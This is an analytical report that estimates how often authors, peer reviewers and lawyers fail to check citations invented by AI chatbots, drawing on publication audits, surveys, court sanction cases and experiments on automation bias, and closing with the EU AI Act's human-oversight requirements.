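If 5% of AI-supplied citations are invented, about 40% of the AI-supplied lists contain at least one, and 8% of papers would be affected if nobody checked. The observed rate is 1.6%, a fifth of that, so about 20% of the authors who used these lists did not check them. If only 1% of the citations are invented, fewer than 10% of the lists contain one, and 1.9% of papers would be affected with no checking. In that case, the observed rate implies that about 85% of the authors did not check.

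The same 1.6% could therefore arise whether most authors checked or hardly any did. But in this model, whatever h and n are, the share of authors who did not check is at least the share of affected papers divided by u, which is 8% here.

### What researchers have measured

When researchers ask a chatbot for a list of references, h is well above 5%. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked more than 330,000 of the references. The share that did not exist ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for a Tencent model, with GPT-5 at 51%. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports 11% to 57% across ten models.

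These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Xu's team required each model to provide 10, 20 or 30 references, while an author usually wants a source for a particular claim. The team describes its rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

Tools that search the web seem to do better. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web addresses cited by ten such systems worked. They counted an address as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By that measure, 3% to 13% were invented, depending on the system, though some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved. A model can also attach a broken link to a real paper, so an invented address doesn't always mean an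 invented reference. Still, 3% to 13% is probably the best range for papers published in 2025, if Zhao and colleagues are right that invented citations rose sharply when chatbots gained search features.

The share of papers with AI-supplied citations is just as uncertain. Jarvis and Penny (2025), in *Researchers' Use of AI for Content Discovery and Submission Decisions*, summarise a Springer Nature survey from the summer of 2025 in which 23% of 3,804 researchers said they typically used AI tools to discover research, close to the assumed 20%. But when asked how their habits had changed, only 25% said they still relied exclusively on traditional platforms, which implies that about three-quarters used AI for this at least occasionally.

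Other surveys also give higher figures than 23%. Cursor's *Elsevier reports* describes one in which 58% of 3,200 researchers used AI, and 61% mainly used it to find recent research. If the 61% is a share of the AI users, it is about 35% of all the researchers. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 75 of 86 respondents used AI for research, and up to 40 (47% of the 86) used it for some task involving citations. Some only had it format references, which also counts because formatting is how the invented references got into the *PNAS* commentary.

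Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, found that 69% of 1,017 researchers used AI for some part of research or publishing. This figure is best treated as an upper limit, since it includes people who only translate or summarise with AI. A third of respondents said they had never disclosed their AI use when submitting or publishing, so counting declarations in published papers would not give a reliable value for u.

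All of these surveys count researchers, but the model uses the share of papers with AI-supplied citations. That share could be lower than the share of researchers who ask chatbots for sources, because someone who sometimes does so won't do it for every paper. It could also be higher, because a paper with six authors has AI-supplied citations if any one of them used a chatbot to find sources. None of the surveys measured n, the number of AI-supplied citations in a paper.

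This table shows the share of authors who did not check under different values of u and h, with n still at 10:

| Chance that a citation does not exist (h) | If 20% of papers use AI-supplied citations | If 47% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 36% |
| 3% | 31% | 13% |
| 5% | 20% | 9% |
| 13% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 8% | 3% |

With the range for tools that search the web, between 5% and 31% of these authors did not check.

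The number of invented citations in each affected paper gives a rough test of h. In the audit by Topaz's team, 91% of affected papers had only one or two. With ten AI-supplied citations per paper, an h of about 9% would produce that pattern, while an h of 50% would produce about five invented citations per affected paper. If h is 9% and u is 20%, about 13% of authors did not check. The true h may be higher, because the audit missed many invented citations and some authors probably removed some of the chatbot's inventions.

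### Corrections in both directions

Some of the 65 publications may have nothing to do with chatbots. Xu's team also examined 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one citation that was untraceable or seriously wrong, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The 2025 rate is almost the same as *Nature*'s, but the average for the previous five years was already more than half that rate.

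One paper from 2022, for example, cites a 2021 conference paper that is not in that conference's proceedings. Sixteen other papers give the same wrong title for a well-known machine learning paper, probably because the citation button on a popular website supplied it. If 0.89% of *Nature*'s sample had ordinary errors like these, the estimated share of authors who did not check would fall by more than half. The correct adjustment is probably smaller, because Grounded AI's software ranked publications partly by whether their errors looked like a chatbot's.

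Other corrections raise the estimate. *Nature*'s count of 65 is a minimum, and it covers only publications that got past editors and referees. An author's checking is best measured at submission. If journals had turned away half of the affected papers, the share of authors who did not check would be twice as high.

The publisher Frontiers told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about 5% of submitted manuscripts for possible reference problems. If all of these contained invented citations, then with h at 5% and u at 20%, about 62% of authors would not have checked. The true share must be lower, because the software also flags irrelevant and retracted works, and some of its warnings are wrong.

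Zhao's team found that the share of papers with at least one invented citation rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Where the rise was 23 points, u cannot be 20%, because then no more than 20% of papers would be affected even if every author who used AI-supplied citations had skipped the check.

It seems most likely that between a tenth and a third of authors who used AI-supplied citations in 2025 did not check them. This estimate depends on a judgement about which inputs are most realistic, and 5% or 60% would also be consistent with the evidence.

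### What researchers say about their own checking

A more direct approach is to ask people. Of the 75 AI users in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 65 said they always verify a reference from an AI tool, even when it looks perfect. The other ten (13%) did not claim to, which fits the model's range, but this is weak support because people tend to exaggerate how careful they are. In the same survey, 39 of 94 respondents admitted copying a formatted reference from the internet without checking it at least once.

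People may also mean different things by "verifying". Six respondents said they ask an AI tool whether a paper exists. Xu's team tested this method by giving 13 models 100 references each, half of them bad, and asking which were valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than chance. The references were unusually hard to judge, since the bad ones had all appeared in published papers, and the models may not have had their full search tools. But an author who relies on this method could sincerely report that they checked every reference and still miss many of the invented ones.

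Only 30 people answered the survey's questions for reviewers. Seven said they check the reference list carefully, 18 skim it and five don't look at it. Only two said they frequently open a link to confirm that a cited paper exists. The other 28 may still read the rest of a paper closely, but their answers help explain why so many invented citations remain in accepted papers.

### The case that the problem is tiny

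For a 2024 post in The Scholarly Kitchen, David Crotty, who runs a scientific publisher, searched the Dimensions index for three phrases typical of chatbots: "Certainly, here is", "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". He found 19 articles, but 15 were about ChatGPT or AI and had good reason to include the phrase. The other four were suspicious, out of nearly 5.7 million articles, which he reported as an error rate of 0.00007%.

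The arithmetic is correct, but the result is only the rate at which three phrases appeared in articles that Dimensions had indexed. The search could not find invented citations, chatbot text with other wording, or text whose author had deleted the giveaway phrase. *Nature*'s 1.6% is more than 20,000 times as high, mostly because it measures a different and much more common kind of artifact.

Crotty also tried a broader list of 77 items from Retraction Watch. He removed 32 that were book chapters, preprints or conference papers, and reported a failure rate of 0.00056%. That appears to be a mistake, because it is the rate for the 32 items he removed. The rate for the remaining 45 is 0.00079%. Both rates are tiny, so the difference hardly affects his argument. He wrote that there was no excuse for letting even one such paper through, and he expected the number to grow.

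Crotty was right that most published papers show no sign of the problem. More than 98% of the publications in *Nature*'s sample had no confirmed invented citation. That should reassure someone who picks up a paper at random, but it is much weaker evidence that review works, because Crotty divided by all articles, including the many whose authors never used a chatbot. Those articles would have contained no chatbot phrases even if nobody had read them before publication.

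A low rate of papers with invented citations will become even weaker evidence of careful review as the tools improve. Rao and colleagues gave three models a simple program for testing links, and fewer than 1% of the links in their answers were then broken. If h fell to 0.5%, with u at 20% and n at 10, just under 1% of papers would contain an invented citation even if no author checked anything.

### Court cases have no denominator

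Sanction orders often identify who failed to check a filing, but they can't show how common such failures are. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and how many of those contained invented citations, including the ones nobody noticed.

A case becomes known only if an opponent or a judge looks up the citation, the court mentions the problem in a decision, and Charlotin or another researcher finds that decision. A count of sanctions is even smaller because some courts impose no penalty, as in the Seventh Circuit appeal that UIC Law Library describes.

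Larger analyses have the same limitation. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) reports a sevenfold increase, but the count comes from court opinions and orders. Either more invented citations or more people looking for them could produce such an increase. Pfefferkorn's sample of 114 US cases, published by Stanford CIS, comes from Charlotin's database, so it also includes only lawyers whose mistakes were discovered.

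Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page from a company that sells software to law firms, compares the known cases with roughly 200 million filings. Langham's figures add up to 1,240 US entries by late July 2026, which would be about 0.0006% of those filings. Clio warns that this kind of rate is misleading because it leaves out errors nobody caught and includes filings prepared without AI. Many filings are routine forms that cite no cases. If one filing in 1,000 contained an invented citation, there would be 200,000 such filings, and the known cases would be fewer than 1% of them.

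Nobody seems to have published an audit of randomly chosen filings, which would supply the missing denominator. The closest work is a test of detection software by Liu and colleagues, which used excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Besides the planted errors, the software found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made themselves. The same approach could work on recent filings. If 1% of briefs contained an invented citation, a random sample of 2,000 would include about 20 such briefs, enough to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point.

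In the same tests, Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, found fewer of the planted errors than GPT-5 did (63%), but 76% of its warnings were correct. Liu's team had planted errors in half of the excerpts, so a larger share of the warnings would be false in ordinary filings, where errors are much rarer.

### Peer reviewers missed most errors before chatbots

Researchers were planting weaknesses in papers to test peer review long before ChatGPT. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, half found two or fewer, and 16% found none. *The Peer Review Process* notes that nobody found more than five.

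In a larger test in 2008, Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and recruited 607 *BMJ* reviewers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the reviewers found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a range of 2.58 to 3.0 across the three papers, so even on the paper where they did best, reviewers found only a third of the major errors. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them more careful than usual, or less careful because no real publication depended on their reviews.

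Other studies also found that reviewers missed problems. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes a test in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that a fictitious paper's results failed to support its conclusions. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study with no planted errors, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

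In the 1998 test, a typical reviewer missed three-quarters of the weaknesses, but 84% of those who replied found at least one, so they had probably read the paper with some care. The 16% who found none are a rough upper limit on the share of nominal reviews, since some of them may have read carefully too. A pass-through rate of about 75% was therefore compatible with a fairly small share of nominal reviews. Likewise, the 85% rate for invented citations in accepted bioRxiv preprints does not imply that 85% of referees did nothing.

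The comparison is imperfect because the two tasks require different skills. Finding a flaw in a trial's design takes expertise and sustained attention. Anyone can find an invented citation, but only by looking up every reference. A journal could repeat the 1998 test with a few invented references among the planted errors, to learn how many reviewers notice them and whether those who miss them have read the rest of the paper.

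The older tests also make it hard to blame chatbots for careless reviewing. Reviewers were already missing most errors, and about 1% of papers at leading conferences contained bad citations. Chatbots have mainly increased the number of errors that reviewers have to catch.

### Estimates for each setting

Only research publishing has enough data for even a rough estimate. Zhao and colleagues expect invented material to be more common in government reports, legal filings and journalism, because science has better indexes and several stages of review, but they did not measure any of these. Their argument is convincing for government reports but less so for legal filings, which the opposing side has a reason to check.

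The table gives a best estimate of how often review was nominal in each setting where an estimate is possible. The ICML figure comes from the survey that followed the conference's hidden-phrase test.

| Setting | Duty to check | Best estimate | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who use AI-supplied citations | Clear, under publishers' policies | 10–30% did not check in 2025 | Either way, since u, n and h are all uncertain |
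| Journal referees | Clear for the text, unclear for the references | Up to about 16% of reviews, from the 1998 test | Probably too low for journals less selective than the *BMJ* |
| Reviewers at ICML who had agreed not to use chatbots | Clear for the paper | No estimate, though 22.5% of survey respondents admitted using a chatbot | Too high if used as a rate of nominal review, because many of them may have read the paper |
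| Preprint moderators | None for references | Not applicable, although about 79% of invented citations pass | The pass-through rate is not evidence of negligence |
| US lawyers | Clear, under Rule 11 | No rate, but 464 known cases from January 2025 to July 2026 | The count is much too low |
| Judges and arbitrators | Clear, because they sign the decision | No rate, and few known cases | The count is too low, because somebody usually has to object or appeal |
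| Government reports and newspapers | Varies, and sometimes nobody has it | No rate, and no register of cases | The known cases are probably a small fraction |

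## What predicts nominal review

Inexperienced authors, small author teams and lawyers in small firms appear most often in the records of leaked artifacts, but they may not check the least. In the model of unchecked citations, the share of affected papers depends on both how many authors take citations from AI tools and how many of those authors check them. If newcomers use such tools three times as often as senior researchers and check just as carefully, they will still have three times as many affected papers.

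Experiments largely avoid this problem because researchers know which faults each participant saw and can count everyone who missed them. However, most of the relevant experiments involve doctors, teachers or paid online workers, not referees or lawyers.

### Experience and team size

Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same field and period. They counted each last author's publications up to 2022 and adjusted for the ordinary bibliographic errors that existed before chatbots. On arXiv and bioRxiv, authors who cited invented works had 62–63% fewer earlier publications than the comparison group. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Of the authors who cited invented works, 51% on SSRN and 32% on arXiv had no earlier publications, compared with 3.7% in PubMed Central.

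This evidence is better than a list of scandals because the team audited whole collections instead of relying on someone to notice a problem. But it cannot separate using a chatbot from failing to check its output. Zhao and colleagues point to earlier research in which younger workers adopted language models faster. In their own data, the arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented citations (a correlation of 0.44). Those findings are about chatbot use, but the team also suggests that newcomers check less effectively because they know the literature less well and find it harder to recognise when a cited work doesn't exist.

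A mammography experiment separates the two explanations better, because every participant saw faulty advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

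| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with good advice, so they differed mostly in how they handled bad advice. Experience evidently helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images with bad advice wrong. The exact figures may not carry over to clinics, where users would soon stop trusting a product that failed on 30% of images. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports the same tendency elsewhere, where junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Inexperience therefore seems likely to make checking worse as well as make chatbot use more common.

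Zhao and colleagues also found that the rate of invented citations falls sharply as author teams get larger. The obvious explanation is that each co-author is another person who might notice them. A larger team is also more likely to include a chatbot user, which should raise the rate, so the real benefit of extra authors could be greater than the measured drop. But newcomers may work alone more often, in which case part of the drop is due to experience rather than team size.

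Adding people helps only if at least one of them checks the material. The *PLOS ONE* paper with the button label in its reference list had six authors, and none of the three lawyers who worked on the brief in *Lacey* opened the cases cited in the outline.

### Firm size

Among lawyers, the usual finding is that most cases come from small firms. Pfefferkorn identified 129 firms and government offices behind 114 US cases that courts had decided by early October 2025. Of these, 65 were solo practices and 51 had 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only 11 had more than 25 lawyers, among them Butler Snow, Ellis George and K&L Gates.

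The 90% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of court filings comes from small firms. Pfefferkorn describes the US profession as "dominated by small and solo practices", so such practices would make up most of the list even if lawyers everywhere checked equally well. Filings are the best basis for comparison because many lawyers at large firms never file a brief. If small firms file half of all briefs, a brief from a small firm is about nine times as likely as one from a larger firm to end up in a sample like this. If they file 90%, the two are equally likely. Pfefferkorn does not give the share, which would have to come from court records.

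The type of opponent may also affect whether an invented case is exposed. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 56% of the cases involved the plaintiff's lawyers and 31% the defendant's. A small firm that sues an airline or an insurer often faces lawyers with full access to legal databases and a client who pays them to find faults. Two small firms opposing each other may be less likely to catch an invented case, so the sample probably overstates the difference between plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers.

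It is still reasonable to expect more trouble at small firms, because a solo practitioner has no colleague to read the draft and may lack a full subscription to a research service, which is why Schwartz turned to ChatGPT in *Mata*. Pfefferkorn could identify the tool in 34 cases. Eighteen of these involved some version of ChatGPT, but six involved AI tools from Westlaw, so lawyers who pay for legal software still need to check its output.

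The repeat cases are more informative than the 90% figure. Five lawyers, all in solo or small practice, appeared more than once, one of them in four cases within 30 days. Bad luck alone doesn't explain a lawyer doing this again after a court has complained. At a larger firm, colleagues would have had a chance to intervene after the first case.

### Prestige

A journal's prestige predicts its rate of invented citations only at the extremes. Zhao and colleagues sorted the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by scientific impact. The rate was markedly higher in the lowest group and markedly lower in the highest. Across the middle groups, it varied between 0.11% and 0.24% of references with no steady trend.

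In Glynn's comparison, journals with leaked chatbot phrases charge higher fees and attract more citations than their peers, which seems to contradict even this weak pattern. But Glynn compared journals known to have at least one case, and a journal that publishes a lot has more chances to have one. Zhao's team instead measured how common the defect was.

Suppose a big, well-cited journal publishes 5,000 articles a year, and one in 5,000 contains a leaked phrase. A small, obscure journal publishes 100 a year, and one in 1,000 contains a leaked phrase. The big journal has a 63% chance of at least one case that year and the small journal about 10%, even though an article in the small journal is five times as likely to contain a leaked phrase. Well-cited journals also have more readers who might report a strange sentence.

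High fees probably matter because journals that charge authors usually make their articles free to read, so anyone can search the full text. Authors in these journals may also use chatbots more. He and Bu (2025) found in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* that AI-assisted text increased faster in journals where at least half of the articles were free.

Glynn's practical point still holds. Journals that charge higher fees should be able to afford a careful reading of each article, but some of them published chatbot phrases anyway. A journal's reputation helps a reader decide how far to trust a reference list only when that reputation is very good or very bad.

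### Written policies

He and Bu also tested whether journals' AI policies change what authors do. They examined 5,114 journals from the top quarter of a widely used citation ranking. About 70% had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of these policies allowed AI use and required authors to disclose it. He and Bu estimated the amount of AI-assisted text in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. The amount grew at about the same pace in journals with and without a policy.

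Authors rarely disclosed AI use. Among 75,172 full papers published since 2023, He and Bu found a disclosure in 76, or 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when there were still about 40 papers' worth of AI use for each disclosure. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with AI policies, and about the same share of journals (70%) had one. Policies therefore seem to have had little effect even on disclosure, and Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports no significant difference.

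The 0.1% disclosure rate is probably too low. He and Bu counted statements in the methods and acknowledgements, but many journals ask for a separate section before the references, and a few collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. In the survey by Trivedi and colleagues, only a third of researchers said they had never disclosed their AI use. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some papers they counted under a policy may have appeared before it existed, which would hide part of any effect.

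A more basic limitation is that whether an author disclosed a chatbot doesn't show whether they checked its output. He and Bu suggest that authors don't disclose because they are unsure what the rules cover or fear that reviewers will think less of them, and call this a "cautious approach". Glynn rejected that description in an interview with Bradford and called nondisclosure "a lie".

Still, the finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes a rule will improve checking. Disclosure takes one sentence, while looking up 50 references can take hours. Authors may resist disclosure because, unlike checking, it could harm their reputation. But a journal can at least see whether a paper includes a disclosure, while a reference list doesn't show whether the author opened the sources.

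Policies at other institutions have a mixed record too. Lawyers at Butler Snow and Sullivan & Cromwell ignored their firms' rules, though two firms are too few to show whether such rules usually fail. ICML's survey is stronger evidence, because many reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model admitted using one.

### Workload and deadlines

Lawyers explaining an invented citation often say they were busy. Copeland was preparing for another trial when he sent the outline in *Lacey*, and the local counsel in Delaware received the brief at the last minute. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues and support staff, illness and caring for relatives. AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Charlotin's database also shows time pressure.

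These explanations are plausible, but a lawyer who faces a sanction has a strong reason to give them. The records also contain no comparison group of equally busy lawyers who opened every case they cited. A heavy workload may lead lawyers to use chatbots, so it could predict invented citations even if it had no effect on checking.

Some experimental evidence supports the lawyers' account. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were more likely to fail to check automated advice independently when the task demanded a lot of their attention. If this applies to lawyers, a deadline makes them more likely to use a chatbot and less likely to check its answer.

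Misplaced trust seems to have mattered at least as much as time pressure in a case AFP describes. A Louisiana lawyer's clerk had found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were absent from the original rulings or misrepresented them. The lawyer said he had believed the output was accurate, although he had just seen the chatbot fail. His clerk had already shown that the office could catch such errors.

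### Automation bias

Psychologists call this kind of misplaced trust automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people act on wrong advice and overlook problems that the machine fails to flag. Schwartz acted on wrong advice when he accepted the cases ChatGPT gave him. An editor who skips a reference list because the screening software raised no warning overlooks any problems the software missed.

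*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

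The physicians given unaltered advice chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given advice with errors. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the adjusted difference averaged 14 percentage points over all six cases. If the whole difference came from the three cases with faulty advice, the gap on those was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors.

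But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. The group with errors got wrong advice on three cases where the other group got correct advice, so some of the gap may come from losing correct help rather than from automation bias. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make the physicians reliable checkers. It cannot show whether the training helped, because all of them had taken it.

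A second medical experiment measured what participants could do unaided, though its AI was not a language model. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Participants read that the system was 96% accurate, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, then on six, five and finally none.

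Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly. This group therefore heard the recordings about as well as before, but changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. In the last block they did worse than the other participants (52% against 65%), even though committing to an answer first is a common proposal for keeping reviewers alert.

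Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. Still, every correct answer in the last block required overruling the AI, and participants did so more than half the time. This was real rather than nominal review, though it had a high failure rate. In the last block, the researchers had also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, and they could not tell how much of the final result this caused.

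People also defer to human colleagues, and an experiment with Greek teachers shows how much the AI label adds to that deference. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was always three points too low or too high. Each teacher was told, at random, that the proposed mark came from a colleague or from an AI system. The student's five answers were already marked as correct or incorrect, so teachers needed only simple addition to find the fair mark.

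When the proposed mark was too low and was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own marks still differed from the fair mark by 1.4 points on average. When it was attributed to AI, the average difference was 1.6 points. Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap with the colleague label, although the simple averages differ by only 0.2. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

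Most of the surviving error therefore occurred whichever label was used. This matters for legal briefs and judgments, where reviewers often rely on an earlier signature without knowing that AI was involved. Vahedy thought a person had compiled and checked Copeland's outline, so ordinary deference to a colleague can explain why he accepted it, but automation bias cannot.

### Effort, pay and attitudes to AI

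The largest of these experiments varied the review conditions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid 2,784 people online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants typically saw a figure "according to the AI" and judged whether it was correct. But the researchers had chosen the figures themselves and modelled the errors on those of real language models.

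Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The extra work made people less willing to object, whether or not the figure was wrong.

Objecting takes more work than approving in most real reviews. A referee who doubts a reference has to explain why, and a lawyer who finds an invented case an hour before the deadline has to replace it or rewrite the argument. Beck's result suggests that this extra work discourages some objections. The effect was small, but correcting one figure takes much less work than rewriting a brief.

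A bonus had no meaningful effect. The most accurate 10% of eligible participants received an extra £0.75, which may have been too little or seemed out of reach. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that payment did affect behavior in experiments where the AI's advice was usually wrong. Across five experiments, participants with this advice almost stopped answering "I don't know". Without payment for accuracy, they also answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned correct answers. They relied on the AI less and overruled it more often when they were paid for accuracy.

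The two findings are compatible if payment helps people who could do the check but aren't bothering, and does little for people who are already trying. Beck and colleagues think their participants were already trying. Lawyers can easily look up a citation, so stronger incentives ought to work better for them. But in practice the incentive is weak. A lawyer who skips the check usually suffers no consequences, because most AI-supplied citations are real and courts fine only some of the lawyers they catch.

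Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor in Beck's experiment. Fewer than half of the participants had taken a survey on these attitudes a week earlier. Among those who had, people with more negative views caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures. Goulas and colleagues found a similar pattern among teachers, where those who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred most. Neither team could assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as conscientiousness.

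The type of error also mattered. Beck's participants caught 82% of figures with the wrong digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Citations probably follow the same pattern. A reviewer who looks up a cited case will easily see that it doesn't exist, but may well miss that a real case doesn't support the argument.

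### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images became much more likely to miss a target as targets became rarer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that later studies found the same effect in radiologists and airport security staff, and that it is hard to reduce.

In a labelling experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), participants missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. This suggests that one cause may be people saying "yes" more readily when they expect more targets.

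If 1.6% of the papers referees receive contain an invented citation, a referee who reviews 20 papers a year will see an affected paper about once every three years, and by then may have stopped expecting to find one. The comparison with image searches is imperfect because looking up a reference gives a fairly clear answer however rare the fakes are. Rarity is more likely to affect whether referees look up references at all, which these experiments did not test.

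Better AI tools could make human review less careful. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a mock AI system drew boxes around letters in an image, and participants checked whether it had found the right ones. As the system's accuracy rose, they examined the boxes less carefully and accepted more of its false alarms. Their overall results still improved because the system made fewer mistakes.

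The same could happen with citations. Suppose a tool invents 5% of its references and authors miss 20% of the fakes, so 1% of the tool's references are fakes that reach readers. A better tool invents only 1%, but its users have become complacent and miss 60% of the fakes. Fakes that reach readers then fall to 0.6% of references, even though authors are checking much less well.

Adding reviewers does not always help either. In the labelling experiment, combining more people's judgments usually reduced misses, but it increased them in one version of the task when only 10% of items were targets. This happened because a majority vote amplifies whatever most people do. If each person misses a target 60% of the time, a majority of three will miss it about 65% of the time.

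At journals and law firms, one person's objection that a reference doesn't exist is usually enough to start an investigation. If three people check independently and each misses 60% of fakes, all three will miss a given fake only about 22% of the time. This benefit disappears if the second and third reviewers trust the first instead of checking for themselves.

### When people do catch the errors

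Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical speech into notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This fits the research on rare targets, since people who check these notes meet errors constantly and have good reason to expect them. The paper also warns that omissions are harder to notice than mistakes, because the reader has to recognise that something is missing.

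*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics. The researchers checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their own notes, but could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from the notes of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. However, a doctor can accept a wrong conclusion and reword it, and the comparison did not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors caught.

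### How strong the evidence is for each predictor

| Predictor | Evidence | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience | Correlation in an audit of papers, and an experiment in which all the radiologists saw bad advice | Newcomers may use chatbots more |
| Small author team | Correlation in an audit of papers | Newcomers may work alone more often |
| Small law firm | Cases in which lawyers were caught | Most US law firms are small |
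| Low journal prestige | Correlation in an audit of papers | The rate differs clearly only at the extremes |
| Lack of a written policy | Comparison of journals | It measured AI use and disclosure, not checking |
| Heavy workload | Explanations from lawyers who were caught, and earlier research on attention | Busy people may use chatbots more |
| Extra work for objecting | Randomised experiment | It did not reduce overall accuracy |
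| Favourable view of AI | Correlation within an experiment | People with different attitudes may differ in other ways |
| Rare errors | Experiments | They tested searching images, not looking up sources |

The experiments give better evidence about causes, but they mostly explain why a check fails after someone has started it. Beck's participants spent nearly a minute on each table, and Schlicker's participants listened to every recording. None of the experiments described here let people sign without looking, as LoDuca did when he signed the filing in *Mata* without opening any of the cases it cited.

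A law firm or journal could fairly easily test how much an earlier reviewer's sign-off reduces checking. It would give experienced staff a draft with one invented citation, tell half of them that a colleague had already checked the references, and record who opened the sources. The difference between the two groups would show the effect of the sign-off, and the group that wasn't told this would show how many people skip the check anyway.

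## What this means for safety claims that rely on human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule, requires providers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

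Article 14 also requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically. This requirement is sensible, but awareness may not help much, since even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when given faulty advice.

The article does not define "effectively" or set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A provider could supply a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button without knowing how many errors the overseer would notice. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work.

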